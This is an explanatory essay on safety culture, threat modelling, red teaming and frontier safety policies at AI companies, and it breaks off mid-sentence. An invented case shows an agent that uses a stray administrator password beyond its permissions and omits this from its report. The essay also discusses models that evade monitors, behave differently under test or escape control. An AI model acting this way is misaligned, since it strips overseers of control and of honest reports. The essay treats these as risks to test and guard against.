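# Safety culture, threat modelling and red teaming inside AI companies, and whether diverse teams improve them

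## What safety culture, threat modelling and red teaming are

Artificial intelligence companies have borrowed safety culture, threat modelling and red teaming from older fields, chiefly nuclear power, the military and computer security, to keep their products from doing harm. Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats danger when safety competes with speed or money. A threat model is a written account of who or what could cause a harm, how, with what abilities, and how bad it would be. Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or cause harm, so that its makers find the flaws before other people encounter them.

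The companies are mostly frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. These firms say that they think through how a model could hurt people, attack it themselves, and use the results to decide what to train and release. Advocates often add that teams of people with different backgrounds or professions do this better than uniform ones. These claims are hard to check, partly because people use all the key terms loosely.

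### Safety culture, safety climate and written rules

The phrase "safety culture" dates from 1986, when a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used it in a report on that April's explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station. The report did not define the phrase. The panel's *Safety Culture*, which the IAEA published in 1991, defines it as the set of traits and attitudes, in organisations and the people who work for them, which ensures that safety problems at a nuclear plant get, "as an overriding priority", the attention their importance calls for.

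The panel divided this into a framework and the way individuals respond to it. Managers are responsible for the framework, which consists of policy, clear responsibilities, enough staff and money, and independent review. The panel thought good procedures were not enough if people carried them out mechanically. It expected every organisation that read the description to answer "But this is what we do already", so it listed concrete signs to look for. These included whether staff follow the procedure even when a quicker method exists, whether they stop and think when something unforeseen happens, and whether managers make clear that it is acceptable for a safety problem to delay the restart of a reactor.

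Chernobyl shows how much a plant's safety culture can differ from its written rules. After reviewing newer evidence, the panel concluded in its second IAEA report that Soviet regulations had contained many requirements of a safety culture, but that nobody had enforced them. It also withdrew some of the accusations it had repeated against the operators in 1986. No rule had forbidden them to run the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts of thermal power, and the chief engineer had approved disabling the emergency core cooling system. The panel still condemned the crew for improvising. When they could not bring the reactor up to the 700 megawatts in their test plan, they changed the plan on the spot and began the test at about 200 instead of stopping. The panel also shifted much of the blame onto the reactor's design, so one should be wary of accounts that blame the accident on bad culture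 alone.

Safety climate is a narrower concept than safety culture, and refers to what staff say in surveys about how seriously their employer takes safety. The psychologist Dov Zohar first measured it in 1980, with a 40-item questionnaire at 20 industrial organisations. *Safety Culture Assessment and Continuous Improvement in Aviation* (Key, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a literature review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, repeats earlier researchers' comparison of culture to a personality and climate to a mood. A survey measures climate only at the time it is taken. Researchers use climate as a stand-in for culture because they can quantify it, and many of them, along with most of the aviation industry, use the two words interchangeably, which makes the literature confusing. A good climate score means that staff were willing to give good answers in the month of the survey, which is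 usually informative but might not be at a firm where people fear for their jobs.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes safety culture as a kind of permission that lets a junior pilot overrule a senior one when safety requires it. The equivalent at an AI company would be a junior researcher who can hold up a launch without losing their career. The paper also repeats the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers tend to treat culture as if it were an operating system they could install. A company can promise this permission in a handbook, but staff will believe it only after they have seen a colleague use it safely.

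### What goes into a threat model

A threat model that is precise enough to test has six parts: the source of the harm, the source's abilities, the route, the target, the likelihood and the severity. In an invented example, a criminal who can follow instructions but cannot program (source and abilities) gets a chat model to write and debug ransomware (route), then uses it to lock a hospital's records (target). The developer has to estimate how often somebody would try this and succeed (likelihood), and what harm would follow, from cancelled operations to deaths (severity).

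The right test depends on each part of the threat model. If the attacker is a novice, testers need to find out whether the AI model gets novices past the step where they normally fail. That test is nearly useless if the attacker is a state intelligence service, which already employs programmers. Testers should then ask whether the AI model makes those programmers faster or harder to catch. Without the ability and the route, the threat model is only a topic, such as "cyber risk", and doesn't narrow down what testers should try.

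Likelihood is the weakest part of most threat models. An event that has never happened has no recorded frequency, so people have to estimate its likelihood by judgement. Risk managers often multiply likelihood by severity, which can hide important differences between risks. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of one death both equal one expected death, but they call for quite different precautions.

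In practice, AI companies have often worked with something much vaguer. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six publicly reported exercises and found that the threat model, by which they mean simply the risk being tested, was more often a broad target such as "harmful" behaviour than a specific one. Developers hoped that a broad brief would produce a wide variety of attacks, but it did not always do so, because some testers with little time kept returning to whatever subject gave them harmful outputs most easily.

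At an AI company, harm can come from an outsider who misuses a model, as in the ransomware case. It can also come from ordinary, well-meant use, such as when a medical answer gives the wrong dose, a payment system runs buggy code written by a model, or a lonely user comes to depend on a chatbot. Finally, the model itself can act against its instructions. This is a problem of alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend.

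Brundage and colleagues categorise the risks differently. They group unreliable models and models that pursue the wrong goal under unintended behaviour, and they have separate categories for information security (such as the theft of a model) and for social effects such as addiction. Test designers, though, have a good reason to keep unreliability and wrong goals apart. A developer can measure ordinary errors on a fair sample of ordinary tasks. A model that acts against instructions may also behave differently when it is under test, and Brundage and colleagues expect this kind of strategically poor performance to become more likely as models grow more capable. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence against this problem than against an ordinary bug. The harm can also occur before a product launch, because companies use their newest models internally first.

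Developers apply their threat models through a small set of documents. A frontier safety policy is a developer's published set of rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

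### Red teaming, from war games to chatbots

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. They say the Prussian army adopted it in 1812. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union.

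Armies also began to want people to challenge their own side's reasoning. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli analysts all agreed that Arab troop movements posed no threat. Afterwards, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against whatever view prevailed. (The "tenth man" in the film *World War Z*, who must always disagree, is a partly fictional version of this.) After the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, the US Army opened a school at Fort Leavenworth where officers learn to challenge the assumptions in a plan before anyone acts on it.

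Computer security specialists adopted the adversarial part of the tradition. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators simulate attacks on classified systems, and by the 1990s organisations were hiring "tiger teams" to do the same. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few AI researchers without a military or security background knew the term "red teaming". Less than a year later DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then.

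Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI red teaming has lost part of the military exercise, which questioned a plan before anyone carried it out. The equivalent for an AI company would be to ask whether to build the system at all, but most AI red teams probe a model that already exists. The complaint seems fair, although the narrower exercise does turn up specific flaws that engineers can reproduce and fix. Official definitions have not settled what red teaming should involve. A US executive order of 2023 described AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". Feffer and colleagues point out that this does not specify who should take part, which flaws count or what anyone must do about them.

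Red teamers adapt to what the model has just done, so they can find a flaw that nobody had thought to write a test question about. A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, so anyone can rerun it and compare two models' scores. Red teaming results are hard to compare, and a week without findings may mean that the model is robust or that the team lacked imagination.

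Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. An auditor might ask a question about the company rather than the model, such as whether a red team's report reached the people who approved the launch. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier security researchers who insisted that red teaming "is not an audit", because people who mistake it for one may share less about their weaknesses. The nuclear panel had a similar worry in 1991 and wanted internal reviews to avoid any appearance of a punitive search for faults. An embedded assessor, meaning an outside evaluator who works inside a company with access close to an employee's, could red team or audit, but would have to tell staff which they were doing.

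### Which diversity, and in which room

Demographic diversity means differences among team members in gender, ethnicity, age, nationality and similar traits. Functional diversity means differences in profession, training and expertise. Feffer and colleagues' proposed questions for planning a red-team exercise cover the two separately, and then cover the blind spots the resulting team might have.

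Majumdar and colleagues argue for diverse teams mainly on the basis of professional expertise. They say engineers are best placed to find technical weaknesses, policy experts to notice legal conflicts, and specialists in a field to judge what would happen there in practice. The IAEA panel recommended in 1991 that plants bring in experts from other departments or from outside, for the sake of "broadly based views and experience". The demographic argument rests more on personal experience. A tester may recognise an insult or a stereotype that colleagues from elsewhere would miss. Professional expertise and personal experience often overlap, as with a nurse who is a native speaker of Hindi, and researchers then have trouble telling which of them helped.

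Variety among testers might matter more than their number. Suppose that each of ten testers has a 50% chance of missing a certain flaw, and that their misses are independent. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about one in a thousand. Now suppose that the flaw appears only in Hindi and none of the testers reads Hindi. All ten will miss it, and so would a hundred such testers. This is a shared blind spot, a flaw that several people miss for the same reason. Diversity helps only if it removes that reason. Ten people of ten nationalities who all learned to attack models from the same tutorials may still miss the same flaws.

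Which roles are diverse also matters. Red teamers search for flaws. Raters mark a model's outputs as acceptable or harmful, and a disagreement between them may reflect a real difference in who gets hurt. The people who decide on release weigh the findings against the launch date. A company could recruit red teamers from forty countries and leave the decision to five executives with the same career background. Evidence that mixed teams find more flaws would not show whether those executives take the findings seriously.

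### Three claims and the evidence for them

People who praise these practices often treat three separate claims as one: that the routines exist, that they change decisions, and that diverse teams make them better. A company may run an excellent red team and ignore its findings, and a more diverse team may find twice as many flaws without changing a launch date. Showing that a routine changes decisions requires a case in which a finding altered what the company trained or released, and some reason to think the company would have acted differently without it. Showing that diversity helps requires a comparison with a less diverse team that had the same time, tools and skill.

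Accident research and safety surveys from other industries can show how such routines decay, but not how often they do so at AI companies. Policies and laws show what a company has promised or must do, but they are poor evidence of its habits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve AI companies' policies and scored eight of them at 10% or lower on risk culture. xAI got 50% for saying that it might survey employees about future developments, and Anthropic got 50% for compulsory training in information security. These scores rate what a company has written down, so a firm with good habits and a sparse policy would score badly.

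Companies' red-team reports show that an exercise took place and found something, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld bad news. Field trials and interviews give a closer view of everyday work, but they usually have few participants, who may not be typical. Experiments are the best evidence on diversity because researchers can assign people to teams at random. However, general experiments on teams often use tasks unlike red teaming, and there are fewer tests with AI red teams and raters, which are closer to the real work.

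Incidents are hard to dispute as evidence that a safeguard failed, and they show what the company changed afterwards. But, as Key and colleagues note, they are rare and backward-looking, and they don't reveal the accidents that a good routine prevented. Employees know things that no outsider does, but those who speak publicly are self-selected, and some have grievances or are bound by confidentiality agreements. The value of an outside assessment depends on how much access the assessors had. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for audits, and only at the highest can an auditor rule out that the company is deceiving them about something important. As of January 2026, they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

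## Evidence from accidents and safety surveys in other industries

Researchers study accidents in aviation, nuclear power and factories in two main ways. Some reconstruct a single disaster from documents and interviews to find out how sensible people came to allow it. Others survey staff at many workplaces to check whether a better safety climate goes with fewer injuries. AI companies have had few disasters and few such surveys, so claims about their safety culture rely heavily on this older work. How much we can learn from it depends on its quality and on how closely AI companies resemble the organisations studied.

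### Three theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, five years after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see at the time, which Perrow called interactive complexity. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another so fast that people have little chance to intervene. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they are frequent. Extra safety devices may make things worse, since each one adds parts that can interact. Perrow preferred to simplify such systems or build in slack, and he thought society should give up the most dangerous ones, including nuclear power.

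In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed to defy this argument, such as US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called them high-reliability organisations. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed what these organisations do into five principles:

- Preoccupation with failure: staff treat small errors and near misses as information about the whole system.
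- Reluctance to simplify: they distrust the first convenient explanation.
- Sensitivity to operations: managers keep track of what is happening on the front line, which may differ from the plan.
- Commitment to resilience: they practise recovering from errors that prevention missed.
- Deference to expertise: in an emergency, the person who knows most decides, whatever their rank.

Perrow thought no organisation could both drill its staff to obey a central plan, as tight coupling requires, and let people on the spot improvise, as complexity requires. The Berkeley researchers replied that aircraft carriers do both, since they run on a strict hierarchy but let even a junior sailor stop a landing. The dispute is hard to settle because Perrow can attribute any long safe record to luck. His opponents also chose organisations for their good records, so they could not tell whether others with the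 same habits had accidents anyway.

Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, proposed a third theory in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In what she called the normalisation of deviance, people accept a small departure from the design, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the standard by which they judge the next one. Her account of the accident fits poorly with the other two theories. Engineers had worried for years about the seal that failed, so the accident did not come from a hidden interaction. NASA also recorded and reviewed its anomalies before each flight, much as a high-reliability organisation should.

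An AI company would spend its money differently depending on which theory it followed. If Perrow is right, it should limit which other systems its models can reach. The Berkeley research supports drills, red teams and near-miss reports. Vaughan's work suggests having an outsider compare the company's current standard for an acceptable test result with its standard from three years ago.

### The decision to launch Challenger

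The space shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The gas was not supposed to reach the rings, but on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, it eroded one of them. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, and at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center worked out that a ring could lose more rubber than this and still seal, and there was a second ring behind the first. They judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle kept flying.

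As more rings came back damaged, the engineers compared the damage with what they had already accepted. In January 1985, after some unusually cold nights, a shuttle launched with its rings at about 53°F (12°C), and soot blew past a primary ring. That July a manager at Marshall placed a formal constraint on launches because of the rings, then waived it for every flight that followed. The same month Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned his managers in a memo that a failed joint could kill a crew.

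On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by teleconference not to launch with the seals below 53°F, the coldest they had flown. Managers at Marshall attacked the reasoning. The engineers could not say at what temperature the seals would fail, and one flight with damage had launched at 75°F. The engineers' charts did not help, because they omitted the flights without damage. The presidential commission that later investigated included those flights, and its data showed heat damage on all four flights with seals at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or warmer.

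Thiokol asked for a break, which lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague argued their case again. A senior manager then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers, without polling the engineers, agreed to recommend a launch. When the call resumed, NASA accepted the new recommendation. Nobody told the senior officials who gave final approval that Thiokol had at first said no. The shuttle launched the next morning at about 36°F (2°C). A joint in the right booster leaked, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

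Vaughan argues that the managers followed the rules, and that four years of tolerated damage had made damaged seals seem ordinary. She rejects the popular account in which they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The engineers also had to show that night that it was unsafe to fly, whereas a contractor normally had to show that it was safe. *Unsafe at any AUC* treats Challenger as a limiting case for dissent. Boisjoly was free to object and did so repeatedly, but he had no power to stop the launch.

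Some failures are less innocent. According to the same paper, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new flight-control subsystem in its 737 MAX airliner. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, though the airliner's version differed in important ways that the company did not explain to pilots. Two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it relied on a model's good record as a chatbot when releasing it as an agent that can run code and spend money.

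These histories show that the mechanisms exist, but they are much weaker evidence of how often the mechanisms cause disasters, because the investigators already knew that a disaster had happened. *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (National Academies, 2014) concluded that the lack of a strong safety culture was an important contributing factor, although safety culture was not part of the committee's brief. That may well be right, but an investigator might find many of the same faults at a reactor that never melted down.

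### Whether a better safety climate goes with fewer accidents

Surveys avoid the problem of hindsight because they include workplaces where nothing went wrong. In *Workplace Safety*, Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009) pooled 90 studies from industries such as steel, chemicals, health care and retail. They expressed the link between safety climate and accidents as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative figure means a better climate goes with fewer accidents.

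The correlation between safety climate and accidents was −0.39 for whole groups, such as work teams or plants (13 samples, 421 groups), but only −0.14 for individuals (27 samples, 27,639 people). Squared, these figures mean that climate accounts for about 15% of the variation in accidents between groups and 2% of the variation between individuals. Part of the gap is probably luck, since most people are not injured in any given year, whatever they think of their employer. Christian and colleagues also think that a view is more likely to reflect real conditions when a whole group shares it.

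The data suggest that contented staff do have fewer accidents, rather than simply forgetting their injuries. Among groups, the correlation was −0.42 when the accident figures came from medical or government records and −0.21 when staff reported their own, though only two samples used self-reports. Work pressure also went with more accidents (0.33), but this figure comes from just three samples.

Accidents also change what staff say about safety, which is a harder problem. Someone who has just watched a colleague break an arm will probably give the company a lower score. Christian and colleagues could not rule this out, because only 12 of their 90 studies followed people over time. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) therefore sorted group studies by whether the survey or the injuries came first. The correlation between survey scores and injuries was −0.24 when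 the survey came first (11 results, combined sample 448) and −0.29 when the injuries came first (10 results, combined sample 251).

Beus and colleagues call the difference very small, which suggests that climate and injuries affect each other. Their more detailed results give some support to the idea that climate itself affects injuries. Staff's view of how committed managers were to safety predicted later injuries (−0.30) better than past injuries predicted that view (−0.22). This does not prove that climate caused the injuries, because a dangerous machine could injure people last year, lower survey scores this spring and injure more people in the autumn. Beus and colleagues found signs of this, since past injuries were more strongly linked to scores on questionnaires that asked how risky the job was.

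Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation between safety climate and later injuries could lie anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18, depending on the workplace, so in some places climate may not predict injuries at all. Climate also predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because staff fear discipline. A workplace where staff are afraid can therefore have an excellent injury record, which would make the link between climate and injuries look weaker than it is. *How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) calls safety climate "a robust predictor of safety outcomes", which seems fair on average but leaves open whether climate causes those outcomes.

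Nuclear plants have too few serious accidents for this kind of counting, so researchers need an indirect measure of safety. *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture*, done for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, compared a measure of how well people performed at each plant with whether employees could raise concerns without fear of retaliation. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) also studied safety performance in the US nuclear industry, in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. Two of them worked for the regulator and one for the industry's own safety institute. Such studies can only be as good as the indirect measure they use, and AI researchers will face the same difficulty in studying catastrophes that have never happened.

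After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, a review panel led by James Baker concluded that BP had wrongly taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its chemical processes were safe. Most research on safety climate also concerns personal injuries, such as falls, cuts and burns, among the staff who fill in the questionnaire. The people an AI company puts at risk are mostly outside it, and it is an open question whether a good safety climate protects them too.

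### What carries over to AI

*Unsafe at any AUC*, by Joshua Kroll, Andrew Smart, Stuart Geiger and Abigail Jacobs, lists six lessons from past disasters that they think the AI industry has not learned. Organisations misjudge risks, reward growth over safety, keep staff in a permanent rush, discourage bad news, assume that a system is safe if each of its parts is safe, and push responsibility onto operators and users. The point about safe parts is close to Perrow's argument. A model, a filter and a payment tool may each pass their own tests but together be able to empty a customer's account.

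Silicon Valley Bank is a good example of the bad-news lesson. Its risk staff ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would reduce the value of the bank's bonds, so they changed core assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed. An AI company could do much the same by loosening a capability threshold after a model crosses it, so that the company still passes the test on paper.

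Kroll and colleagues therefore apply Silbey's warning about installing a culture to routines that AI companies favour. Documentation helps if people use it to argue about design and release, but otherwise it can become a burdensome ritual. Appointing an official critic can fail in the same way. Experiments on teams have found that a devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues can tell that the dissent is only a role. Kroll and colleagues think a critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. A red team presumably needs the same.

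Kroll and colleagues also argue that teams should be diverse because diversity affects which hazards people notice. Whether people report those hazards depends on psychological safety, meaning staff's confidence that they can admit mistakes or raise concerns without punishment. Their example is the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood. Most models are far less accurate on darker skin, and earlier studies had deemed the error acceptable. The US Food and Drug Administration issued a formal alert only in 2021, and Black engineers did much of the work that exposed the problem. The example is plausible, but Kroll and colleagues admit that they don't know who was on the teams that designed the devices. They also say that research on diversity has measured productivity and profit more often than safety.

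David Manheim is less confident that a safety culture will form in AI at all. In *Safety culture for AI is important*, a 2023 post summarising a longer paper, he argues that such a culture usually requires agreement on the dangers, which AI researchers lack. People also take more care when a danger is constantly in front of them or could hurt them personally. A pilot could die in a crash, whereas most of the AI risks that worry Manheim are rare, lie in the future or fall on strangers. Checklists and drills maintain a safety culture through repetition, but they deal with known, current hazards. AI companies have also inherited habits of openness from universities and of haste from start-ups, and established habits are hard to change.

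Some of Manheim's argument has dated, because the agent incidents of 2026 made at least one kind of danger less hypothetical to the people who build the systems. His point about who bears the harm still seems largely right, and the problem it describes is the hardest to fix from inside a company. He sees some promise in red teaming and audits as substitutes for routine, but expects them to become box-ticking where people don't already care about safety.

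### How far the comparison holds

High-reliability organisations learn by repetition. An aircraft carrier's crew lands thousands of planes on the same deck, and an airline may fly one type of plane for decades. A frontier AI developer may replace its best model within months, so lessons about how the old model failed may not apply to the new one. AI companies also have few recorded near misses to study, which makes it difficult to maintain the preoccupation with failure found in high-reliability organisations. Aviation has long had schemes that protect people who report near misses.

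Numerical safety targets transfer even less well. Designers of commercial aircraft aim to keep catastrophic failures below one per billion flight hours. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that no such figure makes sense for alignment, because researchers have no accident statistics to calculate it from, no well-defined list of ways to fail, and a system that keeps changing. He still argues that worse and less reversible potential harms should require stronger evidence of safety, a looser principle from the older industries that a company can follow without knowing the probability of harm.

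Older industries also largely avoid the problem of models that behave differently under test, as Navaie points out, since a part such as an O-ring works the same whether or not it is being inspected. Kroll and colleagues say little about this problem because they reject the framing of AI itself as the source of disaster and want attention on the organisations around it. Their lessons are therefore better supported for misuse and ordinary errors than for models that act against instructions.

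Kroll and colleagues respond to the claim that AI is different by arguing that the causes of these disasters were mostly organisational. Deadlines, bonuses and fear of the boss work in much the same way whether the product is a rocket or a language model. Fast change might even speed up the drift that Vaughan described, if each new model only has to look about as safe as the last. This is a persuasive account of what can go wrong, but it is less useful for judging how likely a disaster is, because Kroll and colleagues start from disasters and look for rushed work and bad incentives. Many companies have these problems without ever suffering a disaster. The climate surveys do compare such conditions with accidents, and they found modest links.

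Kroll and colleagues also give an example from software, which changes as fast as AI does. Large internet companies practise site reliability engineering, a discipline for keeping online services running. Its main tool is the error budget, an amount of failure that managers agree in advance to tolerate. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once those minutes are used up, the team stops launching new features until the service is stable again. Leaders can often overrule this, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review.

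NASA had a constraint on its seals too, but its managers waived it flight after flight. The error budget works better because leaders have agreed to accept delays before anyone is arguing about a particular launch. It also has an advantage that AI safety lacks, because anyone can measure an outage, and an outage costs the company money at once. Harm from an AI model may be hard to trace and may fall on somebody else. Kroll and colleagues think that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the commitment has to come from regulation.

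## Company policies and laws: how threat models become tests and release decisions

With an error budget, managers agree to accept delays before anyone is arguing about a particular launch. Frontier safety policies are supposed to secure the same kind of advance agreement about dangerous abilities. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the basic form. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and if those safeguards are missing, the developer delays the model. X might be the ability to walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree on what a company should do when it does.

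METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, came up with the idea of these policies, and Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. By December 2025, twelve developers had published theirs, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI set conditions for holding back a release but not for halting development.

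### From threat model to decision: an agent that exceeds its authority

An invented case shows what happens at each step. A company lets an AI agent maintain its training software. The agent may edit code, but it may not touch the monitoring system or use other people's passwords. During one job, it gets stuck because it lacks permission to restart a server. It finds an administrator's password in a log file, uses it to finish the job, and doesn't mention this in its report.

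The threat model should have described this before it happened. The source of harm is the company's own agent, and its abilities are programming and navigating the company's systems. The route is a stray password. The target this time is one server, but the same password might open the monitoring records or the training data for the next model. The company can estimate the likelihood from tests and from records of what its agents have done. The severity ranges from a short outage to sabotage that nobody notices.

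Next the company needs a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) has three tiers for loss of control. A Tier 1 model completes complex tasks but falls short of experts, and deceives people only in narrow cases when prompted to. A Tier 2 model works about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection, even by a monitor that reads its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). A Tier 3 model beats the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

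Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, bases its threshold partly on how people use the model. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic could therefore cross the threshold by giving an unchanged model more access. This suits the threat better than a tier based on ability alone, because the damage an agent can do also depends on what it can access.

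OpenAI and Anthropic both set very high thresholds for harm. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion, and Anthropic's threshold concerns global catastrophe. An incident involving one borrowed password falls far below both. It may still be the clearest warning the company ever gets, and a company that investigated only when a model crossed a threshold would not follow it up.

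The tests need to cover both what the agent can do and what it tends to do. To test what it tends to do, testers could give it a job it lacks permission to finish, leave a password within reach, and see whether it takes the password. Suppose they try this 200 times and the agent never does. If its true rate of taking passwords were 1.5%, they would still see 200 clean results about one time in twenty, since 0.985 to the 200th power is about 0.05. If the company's agents came across a stray password 1,000 times a day, a rate of 1.5% would mean 15 misused passwords a day. This calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

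OpenAI treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, and says it has sometimes assumed that a model crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. Anthropic (2026) judged in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and that it had relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. It also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

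Safeguards should block the route or limit the damage. In this example, the company could keep passwords out of log files, give the agent narrower permissions, and have a person approve any change to the monitoring system. It also needs a monitor that watches the agent's actions and a way to stop the agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training frontier models without live internet access and having teams of its strongest models try to break out so that staff can find the gaps. OpenAI also monitors every internal use of its frontier models that involves tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%.

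After an incident like this one, the team that runs the agent writes down what happened, which safeguards failed and how much risk remains. Someone who doesn't depend on the agent's work should check that account before it reaches the people who decide whether to withdraw the agent, cut its permissions or accept the risk. Somebody then has to revise the threat model. Whoever wrote the old version might have assumed that an agent would need to break into the server. The new version should state that agents read log files and that log files contain passwords. It should also list the omission from the agent's report as a separate danger, because the company relies on such reports to find out what its agents do.

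### Who advises, who decides and who can stop a model

Executives make the ordinary decision at both Anthropic and OpenAI, as the table shows. The OpenAI column combines the company's two frameworks, and the details of who decides come from an appendix to the older one.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) and Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
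| Threat models | In-house experts set them out in each Risk Report | The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviews and approves them |
| Advice | Staff, and usually trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group, sometimes with outside experts |
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership |
| Oversight | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | A safety committee of the board; the board can reverse decisions |
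| Regular review | A new Risk Report every three to six months | A yearly assessment of the Governance Framework; a six-monthly check on whether to update reports on the most capable models |

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects some of its directors. The board and the trust normally learn of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it, and nobody outside the company has a veto. Anthropic requires approval from the board and the trust only when its case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

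OpenAI describes a similar arrangement. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release, but says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Once a model is running, stopping it quickly matters more than the seniority of whoever gives the order. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), reports that OpenAI has built a system, Control Room, that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

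OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) seems still to apply, although it is hard to be sure and the company's practices have since changed. The framework tracks biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, and has no separate category for loss of control. When OpenAI (2026) published the Governance Framework, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but the posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November 2026 don't include a finished replacement.

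The 2025 version also has critics. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises it for taking misaligned models inside the company seriously, but complains that it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. In the password example, OpenAI could say that it monitors the agent without stating what share of misused passwords the monitor must catch.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each level at the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. METR quotes levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. Once a model reaches a level, an internal governance body must find its safety case adequate before external release. Google DeepMind also extended these reviews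 to large-scale internal use of models that reach its more advanced machine-learning research levels. An agent like the one in the example could therefore face a formal review without becoming a product, but only if it were very capable.

METR's December 2025 comparison shows that the other companies' policies would treat the agent quite differently:

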